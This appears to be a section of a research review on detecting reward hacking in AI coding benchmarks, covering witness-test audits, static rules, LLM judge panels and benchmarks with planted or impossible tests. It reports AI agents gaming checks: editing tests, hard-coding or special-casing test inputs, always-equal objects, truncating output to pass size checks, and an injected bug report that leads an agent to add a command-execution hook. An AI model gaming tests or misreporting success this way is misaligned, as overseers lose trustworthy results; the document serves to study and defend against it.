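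Length, subject and labeling method all differ between the datasets, so the comparison can't show which of these differences makes agent trajectories harder to judge. The test also excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), so the results don't cover the longest agent runs. All 153 excluded transcripts came from MALT, where they made up more than a quarter of the selected responses.

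Training a judge on labeled examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the model's AUC on five of the left-out datasets but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short exercises. A developer who tests a trained judge only on data similar to its training data could easily miss such a failure.

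### Hiding the agent's reasoning

A judge may rely on an agent's own account of what it is doing. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, tested this by having GPT-5.4 score 3,632 exploit trajectories and 2,352 honest ones. The AUC was 0.97 with the reasoning visible and fell to 0.92 when they removed the agent's commentary from the exploits, leaving only its actions and the results. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest trajectories, the share of exploits caught fell from 82% to 44%.

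Some judges do worse with more text, though. In Quan and colleagues' tests, removing the reasoning from the trajectory lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. An auditor who switches judges therefore has to retest which parts of the trajectory to show the new one.

### Writing a test against a particular submission

A developer who disputes a judge's verdict has no test to rerun. Yao and colleagues' system, TestJack, rejects a passing submission only if it can produce a test that the submission fails.

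It works with three sets of behavior. B(T) is what the benchmark's tests check, B(P) is what the task's prompt requires, and B(G) is everything the reference patch does. In a well-made task, each set contains the one before it:

$$\mathcal{B}(T) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

Passing the tests shows only that a submission is correct on B(T), the behavior the tests check. Any remaining faults are in the part of B(P), the behavior the prompt requires, that the tests don't cover. A witness test exposes such a fault by checking a behavior that the prompt requires and that the reference patch gets right but the submission gets wrong.

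Suppose that Flipt's tests check only the default logging level, and a submission ignores the level that a user sets. A test that puts "DEBUG" in the configuration file and checks that Flipt uses it would be a witness. A test for the name of an internal function wouldn't be a witness, because the issue doesn't specify the name. A test that wrongly requires the default to be "INFO" wouldn't be one either, because the reference patch would fail it.

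TestJack's audit agent runs on GPT-5.5 inside the benchmark's own environment. It works in five steps:

1. It makes three copies of the project, one with the submission, one with the reference patch and one with neither. If a test already passes on the unpatched copy, passing it is no evidence that the submission works.
2. It divides the prompt into separate requirements and records whether the benchmark tests each one and whether the submission implements it.
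3. It examines the patch for code that the benchmark's tests never run and for signs of cheating, such as stored answers or code that detects a test environment. It also makes small changes to the program to find behavior that the tests don't protect.
4. It writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it on the submission, which should fail, and the reference patch, which should pass.
5. It gives a verdict, such as "sound", "incorrect despite passing" or "reward hack", and explains each fault and why the benchmark missed it.

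A second agent, the reviewer, then checks each test against the prompt. By design, it doesn't use the reference patch to decide what the task requires, and it rejects tests of anything the prompt doesn't require. TestJack refutes the submission if the submission fails at least one accepted test.

One refuted patch was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to track each album's image files, and the prompt explicitly required a new database column for their paths. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch added a field to the program for the paths but never created the column, so the program had nowhere to store them. The patch passed because the benchmark ran one test, which checked only that Navidrome collected the image names from a folder. TestJack's witness builds a temporary database with the program's own setup code and looks for the column. Navidrome's existing tests also fail on this patch, but the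 benchmark doesn't run them.

### How many passes TestJack refuted

Yao and colleagues gathered 8,862 attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, of which 4,487 had passed. TestJack refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of the passes. Treating these as failures lowers the share of attempts counted as solving their task from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Resolution rate before and after |
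|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4%, 16.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the refutations. On the other four benchmarks together, TestJack refuted 18.6% of the passes. SWE-Marathon has the highest rate, but its 28 passes come from only two tasks.

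SWE-bench Verified has the lowest rate, even though an attacker could hack more than half of the tasks that Rajan sampled from it. Most models may submit correct patches for the hackable tasks. Violations may also be harder to find on this benchmark, because a short bug report states fewer requirements for a witness to check than a prompt for a whole new feature does.

The corrected rates don't estimate how many attempts actually solved their tasks. TestJack examines only passes, so it can lower a score but can't credit a correct solution that the original tests rejected. Some refutations may also depend on requirements that the prompt only implies. Yao and colleagues' majority rule might overturn some of these refutations, but they report its results only for TestJack's low-cost variant.

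### Adding tests before anyone submits

UTBoost (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) and SWE-ABS (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) strengthen each task's test suite once, before seeing the submissions they will judge. Both have rejected SWE-bench patches that had previously passed. SWE-ABS writes tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. It also makes faulty variants of the reference patch and writes tests to reject them.

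Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon with the same model that TestJack used. SWE-ABS rejected 248 of the 2,931 passing attempts (8.5%), while TestJack had refuted 1,265. About half of the attempts SWE-ABS rejected were ones TestJack had also refuted, so SWE-ABS caught 9.9% of the attempts TestJack refuted.

This is probably mainly because SWE-ABS has to anticipate each mistake, while TestJack can examine the patch. SWE-ABS also takes its expected results from the reference patch, so it can reject a submission over something the prompt doesn't specify. But the comparison treats TestJack's verdicts as correct, so any real fault that SWE-ABS found and TestJack missed counts as a mistake by SWE-ABS. The results are good evidence that TestJack rejects many more submissions than SWE-ABS, but weaker evidence of how accurate either system is.

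Stronger fixed tests still have the advantage of applying the same checks to every submission, whereas TestJack's audit of each submission could find a bug in one model's patch and overlook the same bug in another's. They also take little compute to rerun, which matters in training, where a model may make thousands of attempts.

### Wrong solutions in training data

Developers also train models on solutions that passed. SWE-smith, a project that creates tasks by putting bugs into working software, released 5,016 trajectories used to train the open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The project's developers kept each trajectory because its patch passed the task's tests.

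Rajan compared some of these patches with the fixes that undo the planted bugs. He left out patches whose text matched the fix and probed one patch per task in 12 projects, which gave usable results for 873 patches. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the fix on at least one input, and 19.4% (169) did so on a case that the issue describes.

Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed those 169 patches. It judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included the order of results, formatting and random numbers. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

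Some of the wrong patches look like hacks, including one that skips any item whose path contains the exact location used in the test. Others could easily be careless work, such as a patch that loads only 400 of a program's 589 lexers (components that split source code into tokens).

Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same 169 patches without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first review had marked wrong, and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labeled any of these cases, and all the reviewers were Claude models.

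Rajan found lower rates in two other training sets. In R2E-Gym's trajectories, 81 of 485 patches (16.7%) differed on a case from the issue, and the first reviewer judged 26 (5.4%) wrong. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review confirmed 9 wrong fixes among 384 solutions (2.3%). For two of those nine, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the project's developers had made alongside the real fix, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn full reward.

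### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on the DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. TestJack refuted 43.5% of the DeepSWE passes it examined. The gap is large enough to suggest, at first sight, that one of these figures is badly mistaken.

But Rajan's probes found 542 patches (40.3%) that gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. The large gap comes from the reviews that followed. Two models reviewed these patches independently and agreed that only 47 were wrong. A stricter model review then confirmed 12 of the 47, classed 20 as harmless and remained unsure about 15. TestJack, by contrast, needs only one failing test that its reviewer accepts.

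Suppose a patch implements a large feature correctly but mishandles an unusual input that the prompt mentions. TestJack would refute it because it violates a requirement. Rajan's reviewers might consider the difference harmless, or disagree about it, and he would not count the patch. His 0.9% is the share of passing solutions that several reviews confirm as wrong, while TestJack's 43.5% is the share with at least one violation that its reviewer accepts.

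The audits also used different models' submissions and different versions of DeepSWE, and Rajan left out tasks that already had a fix or an exclusion. The similarity between 40.3% and 43.5% could therefore be a coincidence. His figure is a lower bound. When he ran the tests for his 12 confirmed cases on all 437 passing patches from leaderboard models for the same eight tasks, they rejected 31, including 19 that nobody had reviewed. A useful next step would be for engineers to review a sample of TestJack's refuted patches without knowing its verdicts.

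His other leaderboard audit, of Terminal-Bench 2, found 4 wrong passes among 142. He chose most of the tasks because their tests covered few of the requirements, so that rate doesn't describe the whole leaderboard.

### Deliberate hacks and honest mistakes

A wrong solution that passes isn't necessarily an attempt to cheat. Two of TestJack's refuted DeepSWE patches show the difference. In one task, a program had to save compressed snapshots, and the test compared only their sizes. The patch compressed the data and then cut off the end if the result was too long, which made the snapshot unusable. According to a comment in the code, the aim was to force the result to be smaller. The other patch let programs assign values to selected positions in an array, but it failed when a program assigned an array to itself in reverse order. Programmers make this sort of mistake without thinking about the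 tests.

Many patches are harder to classify. On a task from the Open Library website, a patch had to report how many of a reader's notes it couldn't move because of conflicts. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch always reported one failure, which was correct for the benchmark's only test. The fixed number looks like a hard-coded answer, but the prompt had described the example as recording "one failure". Yao and colleagues refuted the patch because it also left behind notes it could have moved, and they make no claim about the model's intent.

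The distinction may not matter much to someone cleaning training data, because a wrong patch teaches the wrong behavior either way. But it does matter for measuring how often models cheat, which requires a rule for what counts. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) counts an exploit attempt only when an agent acts to get the score without doing the intended work and its commands show that purpose. Examples include editing the program that collects its patch and trying many random seeds to reconstruct hidden answers. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, since some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Attempts count even if they fail or the agent later reverses them.

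The researchers applied this rule to 2,912 trajectories from fourteen models working on 26 long engineering tasks. Language models read every trajectory, and people checked each finding included in the total. The researchers found exploit attempts in 38 trajectories, or 1.3%. They left out eleven borderline cases, such as an agent briefly editing a local build script, and recorded false claims of success separately.

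Cole and colleagues consider ten of the 38 cases the least clear-cut. In these, the task was to write a program that turns unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models, and the agent's program returned stored copies of the public examples. Without these ten cases, the rate is 1.0%.

Ordinary failures to generalize were much more common than exploits. On the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every check on the visible cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. The whole benchmark had only 38 exploits, so most of these failures didn't meet the rule for cheating.

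## Combining the outputs into one verdict

A thorough audit of a task can produce a warning from static analysis, a model's written finding, an exploit that passed the tests, and doubts about solutions already accepted. These outputs often disagree, and the curator has to decide whether to keep, repair or drop the task. Depending on how the curator combines them, the same outputs can produce a long list full of false alarms or a short list that misses most of the flaws.

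### Four rules applied to the same thousand tasks

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tasks, and the tests in 200 of them accept some wrong solution. Everything in this example is invented except the price of an attack. Static rules flag 300 tasks, 100 of them correctly. An attacker finds exploits for 60% of the flawed tasks it tries, whether or not a rule flagged them. Comparing the claimed exploits with the reference patch then removes any that are correct fixes, so no exploits remain for tasks with sound tests.

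One option is to have a language model read the code around each static finding and decide whether the warning is real. This should raise precision, because the model can recognize, for example, that a risky call only handles the benchmark's own data. The effect on recall depends on which tasks the model reads. If it reads only the 300 flagged tasks, it can find at most the 100 that are flawed. If it reads all 1,000, it can also find flaws that no rule describes, but running it costs more than three times as much. Suppose it reads them all, dismisses 150 of the rules' 200 false alarms and 10 of their 100 correct flags, and adds 50 flags of its own, 30 of them correct. The final list would have 190 tasks, 120 of them flawed.

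A union lists every task that either the rules or the attacker flags. The rules catch 100 flawed tasks and the attacker catches 60 of the 100 that the rules miss, so the union finds 160. It also includes all 200 of the rules' false alarms.

A cascade tries to exploit only the tasks that the rules flagged and lists those where it succeeds. It raises no false alarms but finds only 60 of the 200 flawed tasks.

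A weighted score adds the points from each stage and lists the tasks that reach a cut-off. If a static flag is worth one point and an exploit two, a cut-off of one point gives the same list as the union, and a cut-off of three gives the same list as the cascade. A cut-off of two gives the 120 tasks with an exploit. The score lets the curator choose the balance between precision and recall after seeing the results, but it requires running every stage on every task.

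| Rule | Tasks listed | Of these, flawed | Precision | Recall | Cost of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules alone | 300 | 100 | 33% | 50% | None |
| Leads for a model | 190 | 120 | 63% | 60% | None, but the model reads every task |
| Union | 360 | 160 | 44% | 80% | $29 |
| Cascade | 60 | 60 | 100% | 30% | $9 |
| Weighted score, cut-off of two | 120 | 120 | 100% | 60% | $29 |

The prices are based on Rajan's attack with Sonnet 4, which cost just under three cents per task. They don't include the time the containers take to run the patches or the cost of checking exploits against the reference.

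At three cents per task, the cascade saves too little to be worthwhile. Skipping the 700 unflagged tasks saves $20 but misses 60 flaws that would have cost about 33 cents each to find. If the attacker were an agent that cost $10 per task, attacking every task would cost $10,000 and the cascade would cost $3,000, so a curator might reasonably prefer the cascade. The flags also help decide which tasks to attack first. In this example, the attacker finds one exploit for every five flagged tasks it tries, compared with one for every twelve or so unflagged tasks.

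The union's main drawback is the time people spend reviewing its false alarms. After the attacks, 240 of its 360 tasks have a static flag but no exploit, and only 40 of these are flawed. An engineer would need 80 hours to review all 240 at 20 minutes each. A failed attack is some evidence that a task is sound, and here it lowers the chance that a flagged task is flawed from one in three to one in six.

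The cascade's perfect precision depends on the check against the reference patch. Without it, three of the 14 tasks on Rajan's list from Sonnet 4 would have been false alarms, lowering precision to 79%.

### When the stages miss the same flaws

The figures for the union and the cascade assume that the two stages err independently, so that a flaw the rules miss is no harder for the attacker to find than any other. Write s for the share of flaws that the rules catch, a for the share that the attacker would catch if it tried every task, and c for the share that both catch. Then

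$$\text{recall of the union} = s + a - c, \qquad \text{recall of the cascade} = c$$

The two recalls always add up to s + a, which is 1.1 in the example, so more overlap raises the cascade's recall and lowers the union's by the same amount. If the stages are independent, c = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the attacker can exploit every flaw that the rules catch, c rises to 0.5. The union then finds only 120 flaws, no more than the attacker would find alone, and the cascade finds 100. If the stages overlap as little as possible, c is 0.1, the union finds all 200 flaws, and the cascade finds 20.

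Overlap probably depends on the type of flaw. Static rules are good at finding shared folders and risky function calls, while an attacker that writes wrong patches mostly finds tests that check too little. A static rule is unlikely to flag a test suite for lacking one particular test, so a cascade that starts with static rules would skip many of the tasks where such an attacker does best. Overlap should be greater when the attacker reads the rules' findings first, since it will tend to try the same weaknesses.

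Shared blind spots can also make an audit look more complete than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 200 flawed tasks. Reviewers confirm that the rules correctly flagged 100 of them, and the attacker finds exploits for 120, including 60 of the confirmed tasks. The attacker seems to catch 60% of flaws, so the curator can correctly estimate the total as 120 / 0.6 = 200. But if the attacker's 120 tasks had included all 100 confirmed ones, the same calculation would give 120 / 1.0 = 120, leaving out the 80 flaws that both stages missed.

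### A finding's path through BenchJack

Wang and colleagues' BenchJack uses static findings as leads and keeps a separate record of the exploits that worked. One example of a finding is AgentBench's `eval()` call, which runs an agent's answer as code.

A static tool matches the call and reports its file and line. BenchJack's coding agent reads the surrounding code to check that the match isn't harmless, then writes a line in the ledger for each affected task. With an invented task name and explanation, a line would look like this:

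```json
{"task": "dbbench-17", "vulnerability": "V3", "severity": "CRITICAL",
 "hacked": false, "explanation": "The grader runs the agent's answer as code"}
```

V3 is the class for remote code execution. The severity is the coding agent's estimate of how serious the flaw is for this task. `"hacked": false` means nobody has yet shown that the flaw can raise a score. If the coding agent doesn't write the ledger, BenchJack prompts it again to do only that.

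The next stage builds and runs an exploit, then writes a second file listing only the tasks the exploit passed, each marked "hacked": true. The instructions forbid the coding agent from overwriting the ledger. For AgentBench, the second file should cover the 300 database tasks and none of the other 603.

A flaw that is missing from the second file may still be exploitable. BenchJack instructs the coding agent to find the simplest exploit that works on as many tasks as possible, so the agent doesn't need to try every entry in the ledger. The audit therefore reported 219 flaws but only ten exploits, one for each benchmark. The AgentBench exploit, for example, raised the score without the exposed Docker socket. If the second file replaced the ledger, maintainers could fix the `eval()` call and never learn about the socket.

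Treating every entry in the ledger as proven would be just as misleading. The entries range from code that gives an agent control of the grader to settings that may never help an agent, and the severity labels are predictions. The two records also have different uses. A reader deciding whether to trust a published score needs to know which tasks an exploit passed, while a maintainer planning repairs needs to know every plausible weakness.

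Keeping the outputs separate also prevents double counting. The coding agent has already seen the rule's output when it calls a flagged line dangerous, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent warning about the same line.

The second file can still overstate what BenchJack has shown. If an exploit should work the same way on every task, the instructions allow a single entry for "all_tasks", even if BenchJack ran only a small sample of the tasks. The published rates avoid this problem because they come from full runs. The last stage summarizes the findings in a report with one hackability rating, from low to critical. The instructions give no formula for this rating, so two audits with similar findings could easily receive different ratings.

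### A quality score that can keep a hackable task

Rajan uses a weighted score to decide which tasks to repair. His environment quality score for a task t is

$$\mathrm{EQS}(t) = 0.35\,V + 0.20\,F_1 + 0.15\,D + 0.30\,(1 - H)$$

- V measures how well the tests separate good candidate patches from bad ones.
- F₁ measures how closely an LLM judge's verdicts agree with the results of running the code.
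- D measures how learnable the task is for a range of models.
- H is the share of attempted exploits that pass.

Rajan keeps tasks that score above 0.70, sends those between 0.40 and 0.70 to repair, and drops those below 0.40. Of the 50 sampled tasks, 38 were kept, 11 went to repair and one was dropped. Rajan chose the weights in advance instead of fitting them to data, and he uses the score only to select tasks for repair.

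A task with V = 0.8, F₁ = 0.7 and D = 0.6 scores 0.28 + 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.51 on these three terms. If half of the exploits pass, the remaining term adds 0.15, and the task goes to repair with a total of 0.66. If 30% pass, that term adds 0.21, and the task is kept with a total of 0.72.

But a task with H = 0.3 has exploits that work, and a model that finds one during training gets full reward for it, even though 70% of the attacker's attempts failed. Such a task can stay in the dataset because the terms in the score can compensate for one another. With these values of V, F₁ and D, it stays as long as H is below about 0.37. If those three terms were perfect, it would stay at any H below 1, although V would probably fall if so many wrong patches passed.

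H also depends on how many failing patches the attacker proposes, even though those patches don't make the tests any stronger. If the attacker proposes only one patch and it passes, H is 1. If it proposes the same patch along with two that fail, H is 0.33, which is low enough to keep the example task.

The results from the 50 tasks suggest that this matters in practice. Rajan's later checks showed that 11 of the tasks were hackable. The score had also sent 11 tasks to repair, but only eight of them were hackable, so the repair list had a precision and a recall of 73% each as a detector of hackable tasks. The score dropped only one task, so it kept at least two of the three hackable tasks that it didn't send to repair. The three tasks it sent to repair that weren't hackable were the ones where the attacker had only written the real fix, presumably because H had counted those fixes as exploits.

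A curator could avoid the first problem by sending every task with a confirmed exploit for repair, whatever its weighted score, and using the score only to set the order of repair. The score would still help with tasks that have no known exploit, where weak discrimination or an unreliable judge may justify a closer look.

### OpenAI's cascade with human reviewers

People can be the last stage of a cascade. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

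In one review, investigator agents could open the repository, run tests and examine why models had failed. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment. This review marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and escalated disagreements, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were marked as broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

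At five reviews per task, the filter cut the engineers' work from 3,655 reviews for the whole benchmark to 1,430 for the flagged tasks. Its precision was 70% according to the agent-led review and 87% according to the engineers. Its recall is unknown, because OpenAI doesn't report checking any of the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag. If a tenth of those were also broken, between 33% and 40% of the benchmark would be broken.

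The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the agents and the engineers agreed in 74% of cases. OpenAI says, more narrowly, that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged in 74% of cases. This measures whether they gave similar reasons, not how often they agreed that a task was broken. The engineers formed their own view before they could read the automated analysis but could consult it before choosing a label, so the two reviews weren't fully independent.

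Most of the categories concern tests or instructions that are unfair to correct solutions. The Decoder gives an example from the Open Library project in which the description specified one space but a hidden test required two. Only the low-coverage category, for tests that let incomplete fixes pass, directly concerns reward hacking. The two reviews differed most on this category, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%.

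The filter may have had the same weakness. It relied partly on records of failed attempts, which can show that a test rejects good work. A test that accepts bad work produces a pass, which is less likely to prompt a close check. This would fit with Rajan's attack on the repaired benchmark, which still found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks, though he used a different standard.

OpenAI's four categories also leave out leaked answers. According to The Decoder, the analytics company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A task with fair instructions and thorough tests can still allow this kind of copying, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how many tasks an agent could pass dishonestly.

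### Voting among judges

Majority voting can also combine several verdicts on the same patch. GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make real software run faster, uses it in its HackDetector. When an agent's patch passes the tests, HackDetector gives GPT-5 the patch, the tests, an expert's patch and a short set of criteria. GPT-5 judges the patch several times independently, and the majority decides whether it is a reward hack. The reported confidence is the share of votes for the majority verdict, so a 4 to 1 vote gives 80%.

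Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges each miss 20% of hacks. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses only about 2%. If instead half of each judge's misses are hacks that fool all nine, the majority vote misses just over 10%, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 10%.

A common way to measure the problem is the effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

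$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

With no correlation, this equals n. With perfect correlation, it equals 1. However many judges there are, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli also tried giving better judges more weight, but established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

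The size of this effect may not carry over to code. Kohli counted as correct the answer that most of 100 people chose, and he deliberately included questions on which they disagreed, so some of the "shared errors" could be reasonable readings that most models prefer. Whether a patch mishandles a stated input is usually less open to interpretation.

Judges built on models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Ten judges, built from five smaller open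 models with two prompts each, had a lower error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent, but it didn't always produce better verdicts. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. On a second benchmark, the mixed group was the most accurate. A panel's effective number therefore shows how much its members' errors overlap, but a panel with a low number can still be accurate if its members are accurate.

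HackDetector's votes all come from one model, so they probably overlap even more. Repeated votes average out random variation in a model's answers, but they can't correct an error the model makes every time, such as judging a particular shortcut acceptable when it isn't. The "100% confidence" of a unanimous vote measures GPT-5's consistency, not the probability that the verdict is right.

In training, having a panel of judges vote mainly removes random mistakes, which Gupta and Joshi found to be the less dangerous kind. A model rewarded by the panel can still learn to produce hacks that fool every judge.

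Correlated votes can also mislead an auditor who compares two datasets. Ten votes on each of 100 patches are not 1,000 independent observations, because there are only 100 patches. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

There is little direct evidence on voting in code audits. Rajan had a judge decide whether newly written tests would block known exploits, then ran the tests to check. With three votes per decision, 8 of the 15 "blocks" verdicts that he could check were right, compared with 9 of 11 with a single vote. The samples are far too small to show that voting made the judge worse, and the judge assessed different tests in each run, but there is no sign that the extra votes helped.

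Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of examples with trusted answers. When they did this for each of eight new datasets, they chose plain majority voting every time over the rules they had built to discount agreement among judges with similar errors. For code, an auditor can build the trusted set partly by running witness tests, which settle many cases without another judge.

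## What each stage adds to detection

An auditor who combines several stages has to decide which ones are worth paying for. The usual method is an ablation, in which the auditor removes one stage, reruns the audit on the same cases and compares the results. The comparison shows how many confirmed flaws the shorter audit misses, how many false flags it avoids and how much money it saves.

A stage can find many flaws on its own but add few to the combined total. In the invented dataset of 1,000 tasks, the static rules catch 100 flawed tasks, but removing them from the union loses only 40, because the attacker also finds the other 60. Removing the rules from the cascade raises the number of flaws found from 60 to 120, because their only effect there is to stop the attacker from running on unflagged tasks. An ablation therefore measures a stage's contribution to one arrangement, and the same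 stage may contribute more or less in another.

### Cases with a known answer

Ablations, like any measurement of recall, are difficult because nobody knows every flaw in a real benchmark. Using the audit's last stage as the ground truth doesn't solve this, because that stage's findings would then be correct by definition, and the other stages would get no credit for flaws it missed. For example, if Rajan had counted only successful attacks as real flaws, the five loose graders that he found by grader mutation would have counted as false alarms, because none of his attacks exploited them.

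One solution is to build cases whose answer is known in advance. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) alters the tests of existing tasks so that they contradict the instructions. Some alterations change a single expected value. In one task, a function has to count certain integers between 10 and 20, and the altered test expects 3 when the right answer is 2. Other alterations add a second copy of a test with a different expected result, so that the suite contradicts itself. Agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. Since an agent can't pass the altered tests without violating these instructions, any pass counts as a hack, as with the conflicted tasks that SpecGuard looks for.

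Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations, and some of them didn't work. The researchers ran each altered SWE-bench test suite on the reference patch and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. They discarded 8.8% of the single-value changes and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because one of the two patches passed. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because that collection of short contest problems has no standard solutions.

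The altered tasks produce many known hacks for testing a detector. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. LLM judges caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is spread over many files. These figures measure only recall, so a judge that flagged everything would score 100%. To measure false alarms, an auditor also has to include honest solutions to the unaltered tasks.

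The hacks also varied by model, which affects how much each stage can add. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated by editing the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods, each of which made up more than 14% of cases:

- editing the tests
- recognizing the test's input and treating it as a special case
- returning objects that compare as equal to anything
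- counting calls, so that the same input gives different answers at different times

A simple check for edited test files would catch most of the hacks in the Claude group but a smaller share of those from GPT-5 and o3. In an ablation, this check could therefore look essential or fairly minor depending on which company's models were tested.

Even labels that follow from how a task was built can be wrong. When the researchers hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written unusually accommodating code. Those agents couldn't have been targeting the altered tests, because they hadn't seen them.

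*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task solvable but adds opportunities to cheat. Its software wraps an existing environment and adds, for example, a simulated file system that contains a hidden solution file or a source file with a bug. Every action the agent takes goes through the wrapper, so the software can record whether the agent opened the solution file, and no judge has to interpret the trajectory. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same principle to command-line tasks.

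This design should suit ablations better than impossible tasks do. Honest and dishonest passes can occur on the same task, so an auditor can measure recall and false alarms together. Because the auditor knows where the weakness is, they can also test the stages that run before any agent does, such as static rules and models that read the evaluation code. But the labels cover only the planted hacks. If an agent finds a different shortcut, its pass will be labeled honest, and a detector's correct flag will be scored as a false alarm. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to recognize than accidental ones.

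### Static rules with and without a model

BenchJack gives a coding agent five static tools, which Wang and colleagues present as a way to speed up the agent's work. They report no run without the tools, so their results don't show how much static rules add to detection. That can't be worked out from the ledger either, because it has no field for the tool, if any, that led the agent to a finding.

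The main gap in the evidence on combining static rules with language models to find gameable tests is the lack of a comparison between audits with and without the static tools. Removing the tools might lose very few flaws, since a coding agent can search for `eval(` without Semgrep, and the main effect could be slower and less consistent audits. But the agent might also overlook dull configuration files unless a tool points to them. An experiment to settle this would run BenchJack on benchmarks with planted flaws, several times with the tools and several times without. Repeated runs are needed because an agent's findings vary between runs.

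*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest measured comparison, though it studies insecure patches rather than gamed tests. In the attack it examines, an outsider submits a bug report that describes a real bug but also asks for a harmful addition. In the opening example, the report asks for a "resolver" hook, and the agent fixes the bug but also adds code that runs any command stored in a certain environment variable. The patch passes all the project's tests, so a detector has to find the problem without a failing test, as it would with a gamed test.

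The researchers wrote 750 such reports, covering five types of attack on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agents built on three models produced patches that both passed the tests and contained the vulnerability in about half of the attempts. The researchers knew which weakness each report was meant to plant, so they could check for it in the code and then trigger it in a container. They tested two static tools and four LLM judges on the resulting patches:

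| Detector | What it sees | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | The patch | 29.3% | 20.5% |
| Semgrep | The patch | 49.5% | 53.4% |
| LLM judges, average of four | The patch and the static findings | 55.4% | 61.8% |
| The same judges, combined setting | The patch, the static findings and the bug report | 65.9% | 72.4% |

The judges were only about six percentage points more accurate than Semgrep alone, even though they could read Semgrep's findings. Their lead grows to 16 points when measured against the static tools' average accuracy of 39.4%, the summary figure Trad and colleagues use, mostly because Bandit's lower accuracy pulls down that average.

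Accuracy can also mislead here because most of the patches seem to have been vulnerable, about four in five judging by the reported success rates. If so, a detector that flagged every patch would be right about 80% of the time, more often than any detector in the study. Recall, the share of vulnerable patches flagged, is more informative. Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of them, depending on the agent, and Bandit flagged 10% to 13%. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that the judges raised few false alarms and caught, on average, roughly 45% of vulnerable patches, rising to about 57% in the combined setting, where they had all the evidence.

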